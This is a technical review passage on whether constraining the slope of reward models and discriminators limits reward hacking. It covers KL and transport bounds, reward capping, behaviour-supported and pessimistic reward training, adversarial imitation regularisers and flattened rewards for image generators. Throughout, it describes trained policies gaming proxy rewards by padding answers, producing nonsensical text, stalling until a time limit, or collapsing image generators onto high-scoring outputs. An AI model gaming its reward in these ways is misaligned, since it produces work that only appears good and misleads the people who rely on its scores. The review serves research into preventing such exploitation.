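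A *transport inequality* connects the two. It holds with constant C if every policy π satisfies:

W₁(π, π_ref) ≤ √(2·C·KL(π‖π_ref))

C reflects how spread out the reference policy's outputs are. If they are single numbers that follow a normal distribution, C is the variance. If no two outputs are more than D apart, C = D²/4 always works. Substituting the inequality into the policy-level bound gives:

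growth in mean error ≤ (L_proxy + L_true)·√(2·C·KL)

If C and both Lipschitz constants equal 1, the mean error can grow by at most 4 when the KL divergence is 2, and by at most 8 when the divergence is 8.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) applies a transport inequality to the reward itself, so it doesn't need a measure of distance between outputs. If the reward's tails under the reference policy are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s, no policy can raise the mean reward by more than s·√(2·KL). Best-of-n sampling gives a simple check, because its KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16 that is 1.84, so with s = 1 the bound allows a gain of 1.92. If the reward follows a standard normal distribution, the actual gain is 1.77, the average of the highest of 16 draws.

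The same inequality applies to the error e. Knowing s for the error would be enough to bound exploitation without limiting slope, but measuring the error's tails would require the true reward of very rare outputs. A slope limit can replace that measurement, because s is at most (L_proxy + L_true)·√C if the transport inequality holds.

Heavy tails matter because they allow a policy to have a large mean error despite a small KL divergence from the reference policy. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso that a KL penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain broken answer once in a million times, and the proxy overrates it by 10,000 points. A policy that produces it once in a thousand times has a KL divergence of only about 0.006, but its mean error is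 about 10 points higher. If the proxy and the true reward both have a Lipschitz constant of 1, such an answer must lie at least about 5,000 away from any accurately scored one, so it can't exist if no two answers are that far apart.

Wahi shows that if the error always stays within a range of width M, its mean can grow by at most M·√(KL/2). The actual change can be smaller or negative. In Wahi's example, a reference policy chooses among three outputs with equal probability. All three have a true reward of 0, but the proxy wrongly gives one of them a reward of 1. Raising that output's probability from 1/3 to 0.4 increases the mean error by 0.067 at a KL divergence of 0.013, where the bound is 0.08. Another policy lowers the probability to 0.15 at a divergence of 0.28, so the mean error falls even though the bound allows it to grow by 0.37.

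These bounds soon become useless as the policy moves away from the reference policy. At a KL divergence of 2, M·√(KL/2) equals M, which the error's range already guarantees. The slope-based bound with C = D²/4 stops being informative at the same point. In the experiments in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang et al., 2025), trained policies ended at divergences between 9.2 and 192.6. A useful guarantee at those divergences would need a much smaller C, which means the reference policy's outputs would have to cluster closely under the chosen distance.

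Another option is to penalise a Wasserstein distance directly. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the usual KL penalty on each next-token distribution with an approximate Wasserstein distance. This distance depends on a table of distances between tokens, so swapping a word for a close synonym can be penalised less than swapping it for an unrelated word. The penalty is closer than KL to the quantity in the bound, but it compares policies one token at a time, while the bound uses distances between whole answers.

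### Gentle slopes over long distances

The length bias described earlier, worth 0.01 points per word, exactly reaches the policy-level bound if the true reward does not depend on length. Suppose the lengths of the reference policy's answers are normally distributed, with a mean of 300 words and a standard deviation of 50. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the policy that maximises proxy reward minus the penalty writes answers averaging 250 words longer. It gains 2.5 points of proxy reward and no true reward, at a KL divergence of 12.5.

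If distance is measured as the difference in length, then C = 50² = 2,500 and the transport inequality allows a W₁ of up to √(2 × 2,500 × 12.5) = 250 words, which is exactly how far the policy has moved. With L_proxy = 0.01 and L_true = 0, its mean error has grown by 2.5, the most the bound allows. The worst case for a slope limit is therefore a slight, steady slope that the policy can follow a long way, not a sharp peak.

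A limit tight enough to flatten this bias would also remove legitimate differences in reward. If adding the word "not" to an answer should change its reward by 2 points, L_proxy must be at least 2 per word, which is 200 times as steep as the length bias. A single constant has to allow the steepest legitimate change anywhere, so it allows the same slope in every direction.

Padding also occurs in real training runs. When Fu and colleagues trained a language model with 2 billion parameters on an unmodified proxy reward, the average length of its answers more than doubled. One model trained this way, asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, described beaches and snorkelling at length but gave no prices. Other answers strung together technical words without making sense. Because the answers had several faults, we can't tell from their length how much of the extra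 reward came from padding.

### Smoother rewards and weaker optimisation

As the example of spectral normalisation showed, a slope constraint can shrink the reward and so make a KL penalty relatively stronger. With a penalty of weight η, training maximises the mean proxy reward minus η·KL. Multiplying the proxy by c gives:

c·(mean proxy reward) − η·KL = c·[(mean proxy reward) − (η/c)·KL]

The factor c outside the brackets does not change which policy is best, so multiplying the reward by c has the same effect as dividing the KL weight by c. Mroueh gives the optimal policy as π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/η), which depends on r and η only through their ratio. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give either of two answers, and the proxy scores them 1 point apart. With η = 0.5, the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. Either halving the reward or doubling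 η reduces this to 73%.

Exploitation depends on how steep the proxy reward is relative to the ordinary spread of its scores. Halving the proxy reward halves L_proxy but leaves this ratio unchanged. It also does not usefully tighten the error bound, because the error e makes sense only if the proxy and true rewards use the same units, and a proxy that was accurate before the change will now be wrong by half of every difference.

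*Reward normalisation* removes the change of scale by subtracting the mean score and dividing by the standard deviation. If a spectrally normalised reward model has a maximum slope of 1 and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, normalisation raises the maximum slope to 20. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training algorithm for language models, does this for each group of answers to the same prompt. Multiplying the proxy by c then has almost no effect if the KL penalty enters the training loss separately from the reward.

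Fu and colleagues trained most of their models with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), using software that subtracted the KL penalty from the reward before normalising the resulting training signal. This order preserves the relative weight of reward and penalty, so the scale of the proxy still matters.

Weaker optimisation can greatly improve a policy's win rate. Xu and colleagues used the same reward model to train two policies to summarise text. The policy trained without a KL penalty beat human-written summaries 7.2% of the time, while the one trained with a penalty beat them 40.2% of the time. Fu and colleagues found that raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. A slope constraint that only shrank the scores could produce a similar improvement.

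A fair experiment would therefore give the constrained and unconstrained reward models the same standard deviation on the reference policy's answers, train with several KL weights, and compare true rewards at equal KL divergence. It should also include, as a control, the unconstrained reward multiplied by a constant below 1. If that control does as well as the smoother reward model, the smoother shape didn't help.

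### Capping the score

An exploit far from the data can gain only as much as the reward's range allows, so a cap on the score limits errors that a slope constraint lets through. Fu and colleagues proposed *Preference as Reward* (PAR), which subtracts the score of a reference answer and applies a sigmoid:

new reward = sigmoid(r(answer) − r(reference answer))

By default, they average this over ten reference answers. The result is the Bradley-Terry probability that people would prefer the new answer. An answer 2 points ahead of the reference gets 0.88, and one 10 points ahead gets 0.99995. A policy can therefore still gain from the first 2 points of a length bias, but the next 8 add only 0.12.

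The researchers compared PAR with other ways of transforming the same proxy. They judged the policies by how often another language model preferred their answers to those of the model from which training started, after adjusting for length:

| Reward used in training | Length-adjusted win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw proxy | 0.1% | 2,008 |
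| Normalised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping also caps the reward, but the cap follows the running mean, so it rises with the policy's scores. This probably explains why clipping failed. PAR compares each answer with reference answers that stay at the same level throughout training.

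The scale problem affects this comparison too. All these runs used the same KL weight, 0.005, and PAR compresses the reward into a range of width 1, which can make the penalty stronger relative to the reward. The failure of the normalised proxy suggests that rescaling alone isn't enough, but the comparison lacks the simplest control, the raw proxy multiplied by a constant below 1.

PAR helped less under GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% when trained on the unmodified proxy, and finished near 62% with PAR after a similar decline. Qwen3-4B finished slightly higher without PAR, at 84% against 81% with it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is keeping the win rate high for longer, which gives the developer more time to stop training.

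### Keeping answers where the reward model is accurate

The pointwise bound is useful only near accurately scored outputs, so another approach is to discourage the policy from leaving that region. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the region with a second output on the reward model, which predicts the next token in the reward model's training answers. A token is *unsupported* at some point in an answer if this predictor gives it zero probability there. A neural network normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so in practice the definition needs a cutoff above zero.

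They tested whether support predicts accuracy in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model in place of human judges. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons between supported answers, but on only 58.10% of comparisons between unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%.

The training method *Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization* (BSPO) sets the estimated future reward of any unsupported token to the lowest possible value. Supported tokens keep their ordinary estimates once the policy has learned to avoid unsupported ones. The policy can therefore move far from its starting point, as long as it keeps producing the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

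With proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, BSPO reached higher gold rewards than five alternatives, including a KL penalty and ensembles of reward models. Its gold reward kept rising at KL divergences where runs with a KL penalty had already begun to overoptimise. Dai and colleagues also prove that each step of the idealised method improves the policy, as measured by the proxy, until it reaches the supported policy with the highest proxy reward. The proof therefore doesn't rule out errors inside the supported region. For example, if the training data contain many long answers and the reward model has learned to favour length, padded answers can still be supported and earn a high proxy reward.

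### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

KL penalties and support rules restrict where the policy can go. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty is only a last-resort hedge, because it leaves the faulty proxy as it is, and that correcting the reward is a more direct remedy. Xu and colleagues correct it by deliberately lowering scores that a policy might exploit. Their method, *pessimistic reward fine-tuning* (PET), starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats these steps:

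1. Sample 64 answers to a prompt and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Lower that answer's score relative to an answer from a reference policy.
3. At the same time, keep the reward model's predictions close to the human preference data.

The third step tends to keep an answer's high score when the preference data clearly support it, but can lower the score when the data contain little evidence about the answer.

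On the summarisation task, PPO without a KL penalty won 40.8% of comparisons with the pessimistic reward, against 7.2% with the ordinary one. The policy trained on the pessimistic reward had a KL divergence of 114, so a policy can move very far without collapsing. However, ordinary PPO with a KL penalty won 40.2% at a divergence of only 9.2, so on this task the pessimistic reward could replace the KL penalty but hardly improved on it. The difference was larger on a task that asked models to continue film reviews in a positive tone, where the pessimistic method scored 98.3 and PPO with a KL penalty scored 91.8. The measure used for these scores also generated the training preferences.

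Xu and colleagues also prove that best-of-n sampling with the pessimistic reward does nearly as well as any other best-of-n policy that the data cover. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward exactly, and the constants in its bound are large. For rewards between −5 and 5, with 100,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, the bound on the gap is about 75 points at best, although rewards can differ by at most 10.

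The theorem doesn't cover the PPO policy either. Best-of-64 sampling stays within a KL divergence of about 3.2 from the model that supplies the samples, so PET searched for exploits much closer to its starting point than the PPO policy eventually went. The pessimistic reward held up far beyond the region where PET had tested it, and neither the theorem nor the Lipschitz bounds explain why.

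## Does constraining the discriminator help in adversarial imitation?

Slope constraints on the discriminator usually help adversarial imitation on hard tasks, but ordinary regularisers such as dropout often help about as much. Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots, where researchers judge a policy by its *return*, the total true reward it earns in an episode. The simulator computes this reward, but training never uses it. A higher return may mean that the policy exploits its discriminator less, or only that training was more stable.

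### How a discriminator becomes a reward

The discriminator takes a state and an action and outputs D, the estimated probability that they came from the expert. It computes D by passing a raw score h, called the *logit*, through a sigmoid, so h = 0 gives D = 0.5 and h = 3 gives D = 0.95.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, compared four formulas for turning D into a reward. The original method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), uses −log(1 − D). Since 1 − D = 1/(1 + e^h), this equals:

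−log(1 − D) = log(1 + e^h) = softplus(h)

Softplus is nearly 0 when h is very negative and nearly equal to h when h is large. Its derivative is D, so the reward's slope is D times the logit's slope. Because D is always below 1, a limit on the logit's slope also limits the reward's.

Limiting the slope of D does not bound the slope of the reward −log(1 − D), which is the slope of D divided by 1 − D. This division doubles the slope at D = 0.5 and multiplies it by 100 at D = 0.99. If D rises from 0.99 to 0.999 with a slope of 1, the reward rises from 4.6 to 6.9 over a distance of 0.009, an average slope of about 256.

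| Reward | In terms of h | Slope limit if h has slope at most k | Slope limit if D has slope at most k |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | softplus(h) | k | k/(1 − D), unbounded near D = 1 |
| log D | −softplus(−h) | k | k/D, unbounded near D = 0 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | h | k | k/(D(1 − D)), unbounded near both ends |

The fourth reward, −h·e^h, has no limit on its slope even when the logit's slope is limited, because its derivative contains e^h. It did much worse than the other rewards in the first round of tests by Orsini and colleagues, and clipping large rewards improved its performance a lot.

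Blondé and colleagues penalise the slope of D and use −log(1 − D) as the reward. They argue that the region near D = 1, where the reward's slope is unbounded, rarely matters in practice. An untrained policy is easy to detect, so D starts near 0 on its behaviour, and the reward there can be only about as steep as D. As the policy improves, D approaches 0.5, where the reward can be twice as steep as D. The reward log D can be steepest at the start, which they suggest is why it did badly in their tests. Orsini and colleagues found log D only slightly worse than the best reward on tasks with computer-generated demonstrations, so its steepness near D = 0 isn't always a serious problem.

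### Why steep rewards are costly with a critic

An action affects later rewards as well as the immediate one, so many algorithms train a *critic*, a network that estimates the discounted total reward Q(s, a) after taking action a in state s. The critic learns by *bootstrapping*, which means its training target is the current reward plus γ times its own estimate for the next step. *Off-policy* algorithms train on stored experience from earlier versions of the policy, which greatly reduces the time they need in the simulator. *On-policy* algorithms use only fresh experience.

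Blondé and colleagues argue that this combination makes steep rewards harmful. A discriminator trained on a few demonstrations can memorise them and score highly only in narrow peaks around them. The critic learns those peaks through bootstrapping, and the policy then adjusts its actions to reach the critic's peaks. Adding up rewards over a whole episode instead would tend to dilute a single peak. The policy receives the discriminator's score but not its gradient, unlike the image generators that Kim and Sim studied.

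They tested this on simulated robots, including Hopper (a one-legged jumper), Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. Each run had at most ten demonstrations, thinned to about 50 state-action pairs each. The off-policy results, except on a much easier pendulum task, were:

- **No constraint:** the policies earned almost no return.
- **Spectral normalisation:** returns improved slightly.
- **Spectral normalisation and label smoothing:** returns improved considerably but stayed far below the expert's. Label smoothing replaces the expert's label of 1 with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2.
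- **Gradient penalty:** the policies came close to the expert's return.
- **Gradient penalty and label smoothing:** the results were barely better than with the penalty alone.

From this they concluded that a Lipschitz reward was necessary and sufficient for near-expert performance in their setting. The result for spectral normalisation undermines the claim of sufficiency. Spectral normalisation limits the logit's slope to about 1, and so the slope of D to about 1/4. That is well within the gradient penalty's target of 1, yet the policies trained this way learned little. Spectral normalisation may have made the discriminator too flat to guide the policy, since the gradient penalty allowed D to be four times as steep.

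The gradient penalty mattered much less with an on-policy algorithm than with an off-policy one. Policies reached their best returns sooner without it on Ant and HalfCheetah, and sooner with it on Hopper, Walker2d and the most complex robot, Humanoid. This fits the argument that bootstrapping from old experience makes steep rewards harmful.

### From reward slope to value slope

Blondé and colleagues also tried to prove that a limit on the reward's slope limits the critic's target, the true Q. Their theorem assumes that the next state is a fixed, differentiable function f(s, a), that the policy always chooses the action μ(s), and that the reward has Lipschitz constant δ. Let A and B be the largest norms of the derivatives of f and μ. For an endless episode, the published bound is:

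slope of Q ≤ δ/√(1 − γ²C), where C = A²·max(1, B²) and γ²C < 1

This bound is wrong, as a simple case shows. Suppose the state is a single number s that never changes, the policy always takes the same action, and the reward equals s. Then δ = 1, A = 1 and B = 0. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted reward is s + 0.9s + 0.81s + … = 10s, so Q has a slope of 10, but the published bound is 2.3. The proof fails because it adds the squares of several gradients as though they were at right angles, when here they all point the same way.

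A corrected version follows from tracing a small change through time. If the current state and action change by a distance x, the next state changes by at most Ax. The next action changes by at most B times as much, so together they change by at most A√(1 + B²)·x. Call this factor, times γ, q. Repeating the argument and adding up the rewards gives:

slope of Q ≤ δ(1 + q + q² + …) = δ/(1 − q), where q = γA√(1 + B²) and q < 1

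In the example, q = 0.9 and the bound is exactly 10.

If q exceeds 1, an endless episode has no finite bound, and the bound for a finite episode grows exponentially with the number of steps left. Blondé and colleagues call this growth *compounding variations*. With q = 1.1 and 100 steps left, the bound is about 138,000 times δ.

The condition q < 1 is very hard to meet. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, B must be below about 0.14, so the policy's actions can barely change with the state. The theorem also measures derivatives by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), which gives A = √11, or about 3.3, even for an 11-dimensional state that never changes. Using the largest singular value instead reduces this to 1. For a walking robot, though, A probably exceeds 1 under either norm, because a small change in foot placement can decide whether the robot falls.

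The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a gently sloping Q for these robots. Halving δ halves the bound, but constraining the discriminator can't remove the exponential growth, which comes from the robot and the policy. Blondé and colleagues also propose lowering δ by multiplying the reward by a factor of at most 1, but a constant factor leaves the best policy unchanged.

Smoothing the critic alone was not enough in their experiments. Runs without a gradient penalty failed even though all runs used *target policy smoothing*, which adds small random changes to the next action when computing the critic's target. For small changes, this acts roughly like a penalty on the slope of Q with respect to the action. It doesn't limit how sharply Q changes with the state, so the experiments don't show whether a fully smooth critic could make a smooth reward unnecessary.

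### Where to apply the penalty

Blondé and colleagues compared three places to apply the gradient penalty:

- along lines joining the policy's samples to the expert's, as Gulrajani and colleagues did;
- at points scattered around the expert's samples;
- at points scattered around the policy's samples.

All three helped on almost every task. Penalising along the lines generally gave the highest and steadiest returns on the four harder tasks. Blondé and colleagues suggest that this makes rewards rise gradually from the policy's behaviour to the expert's. As the policy improves, the lines get shorter and the penalty concentrates on the remaining gap. The scattered points stay equally spread out, so fewer of them fall in that gap.

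However, the comparison is weak evidence about smoothing close to the expert's samples, because the scattered points weren't close to them. The noise had a variance of 10, a standard deviation of about 3.2 in each coordinate, while the observations were clipped to between −5 and 5. The points scattered around the expert's samples therefore overlapped heavily with those scattered around the policy's, which probably explains why the two scattered versions gave similar results.

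They also measured how well D met the slope limit at the actions that the policy actually took. If D has slope g at an action, the action scores:

exp(−max(0, g − 1)²)

The score is 1 if the slope is at most 1, and falls towards 0 as the slope rises. Penalising along the lines gave scores close to 1, and no penalty gave scores close to 0. The scattered versions scored between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on the robot. A constant slope of 2.5 would score 0.1 and one of 1.6 would score 0.7, so these discriminators may have exceeded the limit of 1 only modestly.

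Raising the penalty's weight from 0.001 to 10 raised this score, and settings with higher scores also had higher returns. This correlation supports the Lipschitz explanation, but changing the weight also changes how well the discriminator can separate the expert from the policy, which could itself affect the return. Slopes of 4 and 400 both score almost zero, so the score doesn't show whether a discriminator is steep or extremely steep. It also doesn't cover regions the policy never visited, where a different policy might find steep peaks.

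### A comparison across half a million agents

Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks. Five involved walking or running robots, and the others used a robotic hand to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. The door and hammer tasks each appeared twice, once with computer-generated demonstrations and once with human ones.

They compared seven ways of regularising the discriminator: gradient penalties, spectral normalisation, dropout, weight decay, Mixup, an entropy bonus and PUGAIL. Mixup trains the discriminator on blended examples with blended labels, and the entropy bonus discourages confident predictions. PUGAIL treats the policy's behaviour as unlabelled instead of labelling it all as non-expert, because some of it may be as good as the expert's.

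Orsini and colleagues varied dozens of settings at random and compared the 95th-percentile result for each regulariser, to reduce the risk that one would look bad only because the other settings didn't suit it. This percentile is roughly what a researcher could expect from trying 13 random configurations and keeping the best. They scored each run by its average return throughout training, so fast learning counted as well as the final result.

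Spectral normalisation did best overall. Gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay were about equal and only slightly worse. The order stayed the same when the researchers chose the best settings for each regulariser.

They then ran each regulariser with well-tuned settings and 30 random seeds. On the four easiest tasks, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, regularisation made little or no difference, and policies did very well without it. Blondé and colleagues had found a gradient penalty necessary for off-policy training on these same four robots. Regularisation helped more on Humanoid and the robotic-hand tasks, where several methods usually did about equally well.

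The discriminator's learning rate may explain much of the disagreement. Without regularisation, the best rate Orsini and colleagues tried was 10⁻⁶, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. They suspect that such slow learning acts as a regulariser. An optimiser like Adam changes each weight by at most about the learning rate per update, so 100,000 updates at this rate change a weight by at most about 0.1. A discriminator that starts fairly flat would therefore take a long time to become steep. Blondé and colleagues trained without a penalty in essentially one configuration, so their result shows only that the penalty was necessary with those settings.

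PUGAIL, which changes the discriminator's loss and puts no explicit limit on its slope, did better than spectral normalisation on the two tasks with human demonstrations. People pause, vary their speed and sometimes fail, so a discriminator can detect a policy by its lack of these quirks. PUGAIL did poorly in every environment in the tests by Blondé and colleagues, but those used computer-generated demonstrations. Two tasks are too few to show that PUGAIL works better with human data in general, but they are a reason for caution about conclusions based only on computer-generated demonstrations.

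### Do dropout and weight decay also limit the slope?

In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay limit the slope implicitly, and that the large comparison therefore supports their explanation. This argument is stronger for weight decay than for dropout.

In Orsini and colleagues' large comparison, weight decay worked best at a strength of 10, far above the values common in supervised learning. They used the AdamW version. At this strength, it limits each weight to a magnitude of roughly 1/10, because a larger weight would shrink by more than a typical update could restore.

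Their best discriminators had a single hidden layer. Suppose such a network has 23 inputs and 64 ReLU units, and every weight is at most 0.1. Each unit can contribute at most 0.1 × 0.1 × √23 to the logit's slope, so the whole slope is at most about 3.1, and weight decay does limit it. At an ordinary weight decay strength of 0.01, the same calculation would allow a slope of about 3 million, which is too high to be a useful limit.

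Blondé and colleagues cite the claim that dropout at rate r multiplies each layer's Lipschitz constant by 1 − r. But that holds only if the weights stay the same, and training can offset the reduction by making them larger. Most software also scales up the remaining units by 1/(1 − r), which cancels the reduction.

Dropping inputs can still discourage steepness in another way. Take a linear discriminator with logit h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. Dropping inputs at random makes h noisy, which raises the expected training loss by approximately:

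½ · D(1 − D) · (r/(1 − r)) · (w₁²x₁² + w₂²x₂² + …)

Orsini and colleagues got the best results when they dropped half the inputs, which makes r/(1 − r) equal to 1. If each input also has an average square of 1, the last factor is roughly w₁² + w₂² + …, the squared slope of the logit, and input dropout resembles a gradient penalty with a target of 0. But the factor D(1 − D) falls from 0.25 at D = 0.5 to about 0.01 at D = 0.99, so the penalty on steep slopes weakens as the discriminator becomes confident, and it sets no upper limit on the slope.

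Neither calculation shows that lower slopes caused the higher returns. A direct test would measure the logit's slope along the policy's paths under each regulariser. If dropout and weight decay produced high returns with steep logits, the Lipschitz explanation would be wrong for those cases.

### Humanoid robots and smoother rewards

Recent work on humanoid robots often uses *adversarial motion priors* (AMP), in which a discriminator rewards human-like movement while a separate reward covers the task. The standard AMP penalty is the square of the discriminator's slope at samples of recorded human motion, so it pushes the slope toward 0. *RoboStriker* (2026) uses this penalty to train simulated boxers.

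*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) has the most useful comparison. Without a gradient penalty, training was unstable and performance was worse. The standard AMP penalty and Gulrajani and colleagues' penalty both worked best with a weight of 10, and Gulrajani's did better in the end. This agrees with Blondé and colleagues' finding that penalising along the lines between expert and policy samples works best, although the two penalties also have different target gradient norms.

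Other humanoid projects give less direct evidence. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) used a Wasserstein discriminator with a gradient penalty, and its robots moved more naturally than those trained with a least-squares discriminator. The two discriminators had different losses, so the penalty may not explain the improvement. *ADP* (2026) and *DAMP* (2026) include a gradient penalty to stabilise training, and *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) describes gradient penalties as an optional addition to AMP. None of these papers presents the penalty as a defence against exploitation.

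Instability can arise even when the policy stays the same. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) stopped updating a walking policy partway through training but continued to train its AMP discriminator. The discriminator's scores for the policy's movements still varied widely. A critic trained on such scores has to fit a changing target.

*NEAR* replaces the discriminator with reward functions learned from recorded motion at several levels of added noise. More noise gives a smoother reward, and training moves between the levels as the policy improves. These functions don't depend on the current policy, so each one's scores stay fixed, unlike a discriminator's, but they don't adapt if the policy finds a way to exploit them.

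Another option is to score how closely chosen features of the robot's movement match a reference. According to *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025), this approach has trouble with varied motion data, while adversarial training handles it better but is less reliable.

### Does a higher return mean less exploitation?

A policy can have a low true return because it exploits the discriminator, scoring well with bad behaviour, or because it never learned to score well. Telling these apart requires both the proxy reward and the true return, but Blondé and colleagues and Orsini and colleagues compared regularisers by true return.

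The penalty had mixed effects in on-policy training, which favours the stability explanation. If it worked mainly by removing exploitable peaks, it should also help a policy that trains without old experience. This evidence isn't conclusive, because retraining on fresh behaviour may already remove most exploitable errors.

A high return can even result from an error in the proxy. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so a policy earns more by making an episode last longer, whether or not it behaves like the expert. On tasks where the episode ends if the robot falls, staying upright also raises the true return. Orsini and colleagues found that this reward did much better than the others when episode length varied, and concluded that much of the learning came from the bias towards long episodes. The advantage disappeared when they added an *absorbing state*, in which the policy keeps receiving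 rewards after an episode ends, so that it no longer benefits just from making the episode longer.

Blondé and colleagues also report a clear case of exploitation with a reward that they trained in advance and never updated. The reward came from *random expert distillation*, which trains a network on the expert's behaviour to predict the outputs of another, random network. The trained network's predictions are more accurate for behaviour like the expert's, and the policy gets more reward when they are more accurate.

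In every environment, the policies stopped improving well below the expert's level. Once their behaviour was similar enough to the expert's, they received almost the same reward whatever they did, so they repeated mediocre actions and stayed alive until the time limit. Adding a gradient penalty, which this reward lacked, would probably not fix the problem, because the reward was already too flat to distinguish mediocre from expert behaviour.

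### Testing a frozen discriminator

A direct test would remove the discriminator's ability to correct itself:

1. Train policies and discriminators together, using the same demonstrations but a different regulariser in each group. Include a group without any.
2. Save each discriminator at several stages and stop updating it.
3. Rescale the frozen rewards so that they have the same standard deviation on a shared set of behaviour.
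4. Train a new policy from scratch against each frozen reward, for much longer than the original training.
5. Record the proxy return and the true return throughout.

The proxy and true returns can be compared once each is rescaled so that a random policy averages 0 and unseen expert demonstrations average 1. The exploitation gap is the rescaled proxy return minus the rescaled true return. A policy that reaches 1.4 on the proxy scale but only 0.3 on the true scale has a gap of 1.1 and is exploiting the discriminator. A policy that reaches 0.2 on both scales has no gap, but it has failed to learn, so a good constraint should produce a high true return as well as a small gap.

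The test needs both on-policy and off-policy versions. If a constraint reduces the gap in both, it has probably removed exploitable errors. If it only helps off-policy runs reach a high proxy return, its main benefit is a more stable critic. The test should also use absorbing states, so that long episodes don't hide poor imitation.

Freezing a discriminator at the end of training creates another difficulty. Han, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, show that the best possible logit is:

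h = log(how often the expert visits a transition / how often the policy visits it)

If the policy matches the expert perfectly, h is 0 at every transition (pair of successive states) they visit, and the discriminator doesn't favour any of those transitions over another. A new policy trained on the frozen reward could then fail because the reward is uninformative, even if it has no steep peaks. Discriminators that also train on older policies' behaviour partly avoid this, because they must still distinguish the expert from those worse policies. Saving discriminators at several stages would show how much of the failure comes from this effect.

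The closest experiment so far is by Han and colleagues, who used the learned reward after training to plan new actions. They trained a simulated car on four expert drives to a goal about 14 metres away. The planner chose among 512 ten-step action sequences at a time, using the discriminator's logit and a learned value function. When the car started at random places in a 40-by-40-metre square, far beyond most of the expert's data, the planner reached the goal from many more places than a GAIL policy did.

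Their discriminator used spectral normalisation, which appeared to improve both stability and performance. Adding it to the value function made no noticeable difference. They did not test either effect rigorously. The experiment shows that a learned reward can still be useful when a planner optimises against it in unfamiliar places. But the planner looked at most 3 metres ahead, so it searched far less widely for errors in the reward than a policy trained for millions of steps would. The experiment also didn't run the same planner with a reward learned without spectral normalisation, so it can't show whether the constraint made the reward harder to exploit.

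## Does flattening the reward stop hacking in image generators?

Flattening the reward improved image generators' scores from several automatic judges and a small panel of people, but much of the gain may come from better optimisation rather than less exploitation. The main evidence comes from Kim and Sim's *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning* (RSA-FT), which trains a generator on roughly the lowest score near each image instead of the image's own score. RSA-FT is the most direct test of the steep-peak hypothesis, because the generator follows the reward model's gradient much as an adversarial attack does.

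### Training on the reward's gradient

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each of several dozen steps. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, trained such a model by backpropagating from the reward through those steps to the generator's weights. If x is the finished image and θ the weights, the chain rule gives:

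∇_θ r = (∂x/∂θ)ᵀ · ∇_x r

The last factor, ∇_x r, is the pixel change that raises the score fastest. Access to this gradient let DRaFT, a method from Clark and colleagues, raise an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than a reinforcement learning algorithm. The images improved at first, then collapsed into very similar high-scoring pictures. Clark and colleagues also used DRaFT to generate adversarial examples deliberately.

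The analogy with an attack is limited because an attacker can change every pixel of one image independently, while a change to the generator's weights affects its images for every prompt. A pattern that exploits the reward model on only one image is therefore harder for the generator to learn than one that works on many.

Kim and Sim added flattening to four training methods, which differ in how the gradient travels back through the denoising steps:

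- **DRaFT-LV** uses only the last step, and averages over several noisy versions of the image.
- **AlignProp** uses a random number of final steps.
- **ReFL** stops early and jumps straight to an estimate of the finished image.
- **DRTune** makes the same kind of jump, but computes gradients at a few evenly spaced steps.

### How flattening works

Kim and Sim measure the reward's sharpness at an image x as the largest drop in score within a small distance ρ:

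sharpness = r(x) − min r(x + δ), over all changes δ of length at most ρ

They average this over many images. The flattened reward is the second term, the lowest score in the neighbourhood. Finding it exactly would take a search at every update, so they take a single step in the direction that lowers the score fastest:

δ = −ρ · ∇_x r / ‖∇_x r‖

For small ρ, this step lowers the score by about ρ times the local slope, so training on the flattened reward is roughly the same as training on r(x) − ρ‖∇_x r(x)‖. This resembles a gradient penalty, but it leaves the reward model unchanged and steers the generator away from images where the reward is steep.

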